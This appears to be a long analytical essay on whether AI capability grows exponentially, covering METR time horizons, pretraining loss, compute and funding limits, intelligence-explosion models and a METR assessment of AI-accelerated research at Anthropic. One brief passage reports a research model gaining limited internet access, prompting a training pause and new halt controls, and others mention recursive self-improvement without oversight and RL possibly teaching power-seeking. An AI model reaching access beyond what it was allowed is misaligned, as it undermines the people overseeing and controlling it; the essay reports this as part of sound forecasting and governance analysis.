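The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to this kind of skepticism, but *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) argues that the skeptics' strongest arguments concern only speed and scale. These arguments suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than believers in imminent superintelligence expect, but they don't show that AI is heading in a different direction. Williams adds that none of them is conclusive, so governments should take seriously the possibility that the believers are right.

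Williams thinks the believers have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. By contrast, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Williams also cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, about as fast as capability grows in the oversight example.

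A single surprise proves little about forecasters who make many predictions, since an event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. The result still counts against them, because someone who gave the gold medal a 50 percent chance would have rated it about 22 times as likely as they did. But believers have also been wrong, as with Good's and Moravec's early dates for machine intelligence. Kokotajlo's success is impressive partly because such forecasts have so often failed.

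Kokotajlo's record also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In their *guide*, they call his 2021 predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say that his predictions about its effects on society, overall, didn't even get the direction right. He conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. Someone who correctly predicts AI's capabilities may therefore still be wrong about how people will use it.

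## Is the growth exponential, and can it last?

The best evidence that AI capability grows exponentially comes from METR's time horizons. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published a second kind, the prediction errors of their models after the first stage of training. The two sources differ on when growth sped up, and neither shows what might stop that growth.

### How METR measures a time horizon

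METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, describes a set of 228 software tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. A program scores each result. METR paid software engineers to attempt the tasks and timed them, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

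AI systems then attempt the same tasks with the same instructions, six times each, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each system METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a task takes a person:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log2 h − log2 t)

When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the system's time horizon. β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is ln 2, or about 0.69, the odds of success are h/t. A system with a two-hour horizon then succeeds on 67 percent of one-hour tasks, 33 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

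The last step is to plot each leading system's horizon against its release date d and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log2 h = a + b · d

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of 1/b. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons. The exponential pattern therefore comes from the data rather than from METR's method.

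A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which AI agents usually finish much faster. A system with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every such task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were skilled professionals who were new to the project, so their times resemble a new hire's more than an experienced employee's. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

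### From seven months to 3.6

METR originally estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and found faster recent growth. The horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, put the doubling time at 3.6 months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, while a 3.6-month one multiplies it by about ten.

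| Model | Released | Horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

If the doubling time has really fallen by half, the growth since 2019 does not follow a single exponential. It may have followed one exponential and then a faster one, or the doubling time may be shrinking continuously. The data do not yet show which, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

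Progress has already been faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that her forecasts were much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take people. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

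How long would it take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year of fifty 40-hour weeks? METR has tested later models, but in May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so Opus 4.6 is a safer starting point. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes

log2(2,000 / 12) = 7.4 doublings.

The table gives the resulting dates, along with those for the two ends of the interval.

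| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 8.6 | early 2031 | late summer 2028 |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | mid-2030 | spring 2028 |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | end of 2028 | summer 2027 |

The choice of doubling time shifts the middle date by about two years, which is more than the uncertainty about the starting point shifts it in either direction. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would complete half of the well-defined software projects that take a capable newcomer a year. METR would struggle to confirm this, since timing four people on a single such project would take four person-years of work.

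The trend is also weak evidence about work that a program cannot score. The November update includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. The abilities that would decide a struggle for power, such as strategy and persuasion, are more like choosing a research direction than fixing a bug.

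### Stacked S-curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the Wharton team mentioned earlier (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Growth on their curve switched from speeding up to slowing down on June 6, 2025. In February 2026, they presented the curve as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, but said continued exponential growth was also plausible.

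Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the horizons far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured the error in the horizons themselves, while METR minimizes the error in the horizons' logarithms. Squared error gives a 20-minute miss a hundred times the weight of a 2-minute miss, even if 2 minutes is half of GPT-4's horizon. The fit therefore depends mostly on the few newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

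Later results can be checked against the ceiling that a logistic curve implies, which is twice its height when growth starts to slow. On the task set that Ge and colleagues used, leading models released between April and August 2025 had horizons of 94 to 138 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. The same models have longer horizons on METR's newer task set, which raises the implied ceiling to four to seven hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The lower end of its uncertainty interval is 5.3 hours, within the range of implied ceilings, so this result alone doesn't settle the matter, but METR found in its November update, which used longer tasks, that growth was continuing. METR had warned that fitting an S-curve to data from the early, steep part of the curve is unreliable, because small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated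 ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also offered a more interesting model in which the horizon is a product of two technologies:

horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

Here "base" is the gain from an AI model's first stage of training and similar improvements, "reasoning" is the gain from learning to work through problems step by step, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. Base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. The base curve began to slow in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to slow in June 2026. This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which this model's forecast levels off unless there is a new breakthrough. The actual horizon was already ahead of METR's older trend in February.

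A theorem in the same paper covers the case where capability is the product of k technologies, each following an S-curve, that begin to level off at evenly spaced times. With three technologies, capability first grows like e^(3x), where x is time. It grows like e^(2x) after the first technology levels off, like e^x after the second, and stops growing after the third. Each growth phase looks exponential, so someone who saw only one of them would have no reason to expect growth to stop.

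The theorem also predicts that doubling times will lengthen, but METR's have become shorter. In the example, the doubling time lengthens from 0.23 units of time to 0.35 and then 0.69, because fewer technologies are still improving. This happens in the simplified model because all its technologies are improving from the beginning. In practice, new ones can appear later. If each new technology eventually makes the horizon eight times longer, and one arrives every 21 months, the horizon doubles every seven months on average. It would double faster if new technologies arrived more often or if each lengthened the horizon by more.

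The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist sees this kind of pattern in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, he argues that the rate of improvement in each company's models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, rose once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's rose in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. He suspects the two companies adopted the same technique at different times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) instead attributes most of Anthropic's continuing fast pace to AI's help with the research.

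Stacked S-curves are a believable account of how the growth happens, but they don't provide a date for its end.

### Whether each doubling means the same thing

METR's logistic fit assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from data on 26 AI systems. They found that the assumption holds fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

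The correction changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. It cannot explain the fast growth since early 2025, because the best models had already left the flat region by then. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in about a year, doubling about every three months. Growth was, if anything, slower while models were crossing the flat region, where doublings were easier. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every five or six months on average.

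Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's. But they see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay regular beyond about 30 hours, where METR's data end. For longer tasks, difficulty could again barely increase with length, so that horizons would shoot up with little real improvement, or it could increase steeply, so that real improvement would look like stagnation.

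Another weakness is that METR treats its estimates of how long tasks take people as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post with mostly AI-written code, allowed for people who failed the tasks, tasks with few attempts, and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

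Both results can be true because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line on the chart up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date of a 2,000-hour horizon by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. If METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, those tasks look shorter than they should and the true growth is faster than METR estimates, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this possible bias.

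The measured growth rate depends more on the choice of tasks than on the timing. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The rate is therefore uncertain by at least a fifth, but every reasonable choice of tasks tried so far still shows growth.

### A sudden drop in pretraining loss

The second kind of evidence is pretraining loss, a model's prediction error after the first stage of training. It is an average over N pieces of unseen text, called tokens:

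loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Perplexity is e^loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.

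*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. The ratio between the two rates depends on the method, and METR's range is roughly four to ten.

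Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the figures as rare confirmation from inside a company that pretraining can still improve models. The figures are also relevant to the Wharton model, in which Ge and colleagues held that gains from pretraining had leveled off because larger training runs cost too much. They were largely right about the past, since OpenAI's loss fell very slowly for about three years, but it then started falling quickly again.

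A less dramatic explanation for the break in METR's chart is that several years of improvements arrived together. The LessWrong user gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which notes that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The break falls at almost exactly that time.

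If gw is right, the slow period was artificially slow and the fast one is artificially fast, so the average over both would be a better guide. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. The recent pace is about 2.7 times that average, still a marked acceleration but much less than sevenfold.

The recent pace also can't last long. If it fell by 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years, and a model with zero loss would predict every character of unfamiliar code with certainty. No model can do that, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to name a variable. The loss has to flatten somewhere above zero, although nobody knows where. Capability could still keep growing, because a small gain in prediction near that floor might reflect a large gain in understanding.

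Other measures show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a December 5 note in which METR found no change of trend in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own capability index. METR suggests that models differ in a second skill besides prediction, namely how well they use additional output, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores when the loss hardly moves. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly in reasoning and its 2026 models more in prediction, which would have kept overall capability rising steadily. METR calls this a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

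On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years. The companies measured loss on different text, so the levels aren't comparable. Kaplan adds that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores with almost no change in loss.

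The sevenfold figure is therefore poor evidence that AI as a whole is suddenly improving seven times faster, but much better evidence that pretraining can still improve models. The time horizons remain the strongest evidence for exponential growth, though they mainly cover software tasks.

### Computing, chips, money and data

Brooks's three ways for an exponential to fail include physical limits and weak demand, and both apply to the resources that AI companies buy. Computing is the most important of them. In her November essay, Cotra treats a model's overall capability as a product:

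effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

If every year training compute triples and better algorithms make each unit of it four times as useful, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and doubles about every 3.3 months. If a halt in the supply of chips stopped training compute from growing but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow exponentially, doubling every six months.

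Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so a lack of chips could limit how much they can improve algorithms. Some economists have argued that this bottleneck would cancel most of the benefit of extra research labor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent events rule out the strongest version of that view, because the pace of AI progress roughly doubled with no matching acceleration in computing. He still considers a later bottleneck plausible, because some algorithms may show their advantage only in very large training runs, and researchers would need ever more computing to discover them.

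Kaplan gives some support to both sides. He writes that better algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders usually estimate. That leaves room for capability to grow by using more computing power. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

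Chip supply can limit growth even when AI companies can afford to buy more. While AI uses a small share of some component, such as memory, companies can get more by outbidding the makers of phones and cars. If AI already uses half of the supply, outbidding everyone else allows only one more doubling. After that, AI's use can grow only as fast as manufacturers add factories, which take years to build. The limit could therefore arrive quite suddenly, after a long period in which supply seemed to keep up.

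Each improvement in loss also tends to require more computing than the last. Under observed scaling laws, reducing the avoidable part of the loss by a fixed percentage means multiplying the computing by a fixed factor. If an eightfold increase in computing removes 10 percent of the avoidable loss, removing 27 percent takes three such increases, or 512 times as much computing. Better algorithms have so far offset much of this increase.

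Whether investors will keep paying depends on revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. The company had an operating loss of $567 million and future spending commitments of about $895 billion, equal to some 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would double in less than six months, so the company might be able to meet these commitments, but only if growth continues. If customers stopped finding each new model worth the extra cost, funding could run out long before AI development reached physical limits.

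Data is another limit. Pretraining relies on text written by people, and the amount they write doesn't double every few months. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit, since a model can practice on new programming problems if a computer can grade its answers. When a program can't grade them, developers need human judgment, which is slow and expensive, or another model's judgment, which may be wrong. Data is also scarce for Goldberg's robots, which have to collect experience in real time. A lack of data is therefore more likely to make AI progress uneven than to stop it everywhere. Models might keep improving exponentially at programming while their strategic judgment improves slowly.

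No one knows when growth will reach any of these limits. Computing power and money look most likely to slow it within a few years, because the supply of both has to expand enormously just to maintain the present rate.

### Stopping on purpose

People can also decide to end the growth, and OpenAI has shown that a leading company can stop for a short time. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

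These pauses made little difference to the trend. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 11 days amount to a tenth of a doubling, or about 7 percent growth in capability. Researchers could presumably keep thinking about new methods during the pause. The pause matters more because it shows that a company can interrupt its most valuable work when something goes wrong, which the committee in *AI 2027* chose not to do.

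On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested perplexity, which Pachocki's post used, as the measure. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

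Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose because developers already track it, it changes smoothly, and it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a cap on computing power would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz calls it a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than computing power alone. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

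Kaplan replied that he was eager to work on shared measures and that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he doubted that loss could be the basis of a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and developers could easily game it. For example, a company could keep a very capable model's measured loss high by leaving text that resembles the test sample out of its training data. Such a limit would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Christiano fears could teach models to seek power.

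In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open weight models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which he calls far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the pace at which their scores rise.

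Suppose the time horizon slowed in the same proportion. It would then double every

3.6 / 0.52 = 6.9 months,

almost exactly METR's original rate. A perfectly enforced cap on perplexity might therefore only return AI to the growth of 2019 to 2025, which was already fast enough to alarm many people. Companies might also compensate by spending more on the kinds of training that the cap left alone. A limit that stopped growth would have to cover reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning a model does, for which nobody has an equally simple measure.

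A limit also has to apply to the companies that are behind. If the leader stops and a rival six months behind does not, the rival catches up in about six months and can then overtake it. The leader could use that time to improve its safeguards, but to get more time, it would need an agreement its rivals also kept, or a government able to enforce one.

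## Would AI that improves AI speed growth up?

Companies already use AI to develop better AI. Better AI gets more research done, but each further improvement usually takes more research to find. Whether growth speeds up depends on which of these effects is stronger.

### A model with two exponents

Let A be the level of AI technology, measured on a scale with a true zero, such as effective compute. In the simplest model of the feedback, AI does all the research and

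growth rate of A = k · A^(λ − β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much better AI adds to research: when A doubles, the amount of research grows by a factor of 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find: when A doubles, the same percentage improvement takes 2^β times as much research. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

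Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows otherwise. The table uses a β of 1 and a first doubling time of one year.

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.5 years | 30 years |

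With λ at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth before then. With λ at 0.7, A grows forever, but at an ever lower percentage rate. Growth stays exactly exponential only in the borderline case where the two exponents are equal, and nothing in the model keeps them equal.

Yet AI progress was roughly exponential for years. One explanation that doesn't require a coincidence is that people did most of the research, and companies kept adding people, money and chips. Suppose these outside inputs double every year, β is 1, and AI contributes nothing. If A more than doubled in a year, ideas would get harder to find faster than the inputs grew, and progress would slow; if A less than doubled, progress would speed up. Growth therefore settles at one doubling a year.

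Now suppose AI starts to help while the outside inputs keep doubling every year. The next table gives the growth rate of A as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years after AI starts to help | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 8 | no finite value |

With λ at 0.5, the growth rate levels off at twice its old value, so AI can permanently double the pace of progress without causing an explosion. Measuring a doubled pace therefore isn't enough to tell whether the pace will level off or keep rising. If the outside inputs stopped growing, progress with λ at 0.5 would slow down again.

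### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence needs the feedback to stay strong through a very large increase in intelligence. He assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and called this the proportionality thesis. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence passes ten times its starting level in the 25th generation. Chalmers saw that the thesis might fail. If the gains halved each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

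The thesis also does not specify how long a generation takes. If every generation takes a year, growth of 10 percent per generation is exponential but fairly slow. It becomes an explosion only if the generations get shorter.

Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth that the hypothesis requires after that. He notes that even exponential growth is often too slow for what defenders of an intelligence explosion have in mind, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks extraordinary claims like this need extraordinarily good evidence, and that showing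 they are physically possible isn't enough.

He also warns against assuming that accelerating growth will last. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past data and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed.

His best evidence is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies greatly increased their spending on chip research, while the progress from a given amount of research fell 18-fold.

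AI growth could accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, because better AI could also supply more research. The chip example is consistent with this. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings in that period. Research productivity fell 18-fold, or a little over four halvings, so β was only about 4.2 / 21.5, or 0.2. With a β that size, AI growth would accelerate if better AI added to AI research with a λ of even 0.3. Nobody knows whether β for AI is that low, and for drugs it was evidently much higher.

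Another difficulty for Chalmers is what "10 percent more intelligent" means. Hardware that doubles every two years improves about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and Thorstad doubts that the intelligence of AI has grown as much in any sense that would support the argument. Effective compute avoids this difficulty because it has definite units, but a thousandfold increase in it may not bring a thousandfold increase in anything else. Even a perfect model of its growth therefore might not predict how soon AI would outwit a government.

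### Chollet's friction and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues that a system that improves itself is always part of a larger system, whose other parts soon hold it back. His main example is science. Scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments and make further discoveries, and their numbers have grown enormously, yet by his account progress has been roughly linear. As a field grows, its easy questions run out, its members find it harder to keep up with one another's work, and newcomers need more years of training.

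Chollet also denied that a mind can become arbitrarily intelligent by itself, like a brain in a jar. He thought all intelligence is specialized for particular problems, as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and that human intelligence depends heavily on culture. He wrote that children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied the same year in an essay for MIRI. He agreed that no method can solve every possible problem better than chance, but he thought this irrelevant to the world we live in, which is full of patterns. His example is a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a chance of heads equal to

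(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a chance of heads of about two-thirds. It does almost as well as a rule made for that particular coin, and it also works for coins with other biases. A person is more general still, because they would notice if heads and tails alternated. Yudkowsky noted that people can walk on the Moon even though they didn't evolve to live there.

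He cited AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, against Chollet's point about culture. Human players learn Go from stronger players and centuries of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero learned it from scratch in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any person. He added that AI had improved this quickly without anything he would call recursive self-improvement, which he considers only one of several ways to gain capability.

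Yudkowsky is more convincing on generality, and the models of 2026 have made Chollet's remarks about narrow specialization look dated. But the example of Go doesn't rebut the point about friction, because a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. AI research is less self-contained, since researchers have to run experiments, and the large ones take weeks on very expensive machines.

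Some of what slows human science would matter much less to AI researchers. Each copy of a model starts with all of the original's knowledge, so it doesn't need the years of training a human researcher does. Copies can also exchange results faster than people can read them. But they might make the same mistakes, and they would all compete for the same computers.

### Waiting for experiments

Luuk modeled how much intelligence speeds up research when every idea needs a test. In Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a researcher picks the best available idea with probability q and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas work, the chance that the next test succeeds is

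q + (1 − q) · r.

Suppose one idea in twenty works. A researcher with q = 0.1 succeeds in 14.5 percent of tests and one with q = 0.9 succeeds in 90.5 percent, so the second is about six times as fast. However rare good ideas become, the second can never be more than nine times as fast as the first, because nine is the ratio of their q values. Even a perfect researcher has to wait for every test. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

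A real researcher can also make the tests cheaper, which this model leaves out. An AI researcher may be able to try an idea on a small model in an hour before anyone pays for a large training run. This works only if small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), the best-known attempt to measure the compute bottleneck, addresses the same question. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, researchers and computing work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. If σ is above 1, enough additional research labor can make up for any shortage of computing. If σ is below 1, the amount of computing sets a limit on research that no amount of labor can raise.

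The table shows how much research output grows if labor increases while computing stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how each company's mix of computing and staff changed as the price of computing fell relative to wages. Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58. Companies bought disproportionately more computing as it became cheaper, which suggests that they could readily substitute one input for the other. On that estimate, a lack of chips would not prevent an explosion.

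Their other calculation assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading models of the time, and it gave a σ of about −0.1, which is effectively zero. Those models grew so quickly that an experiment of this size became more expensive, even though each unit of computing was getting cheaper. Companies did not respond by hiring many more researchers per experiment, which suggests that researchers and computing are hard to substitute for each other. If so, a million brilliant AI researchers with today's computers would barely speed up AI research.

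The two estimates come from the same companies over the same years, so more data of this kind would not show which is right. That depends on how large an experiment has to be. The true value is probably somewhere between the two, since researchers test many ideas in small experiments but some methods show their value only at scale. The data also end before AI was doing much of the research. A σ estimated from companies that doubled or tripled their staff may not hold when labor grows a hundredfold.

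### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks inside the company, ending in late October, and worked roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

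The public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included the most recent unreleased internal models.

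The "twice as fast" estimate depends on an index whose steps may be uneven, and Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of hard problems. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times. This may be because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its own index suggests, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

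METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose 1.9-fold and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate. But Bot Mutiny reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

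Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that its staff found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether the pace will level off.

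METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

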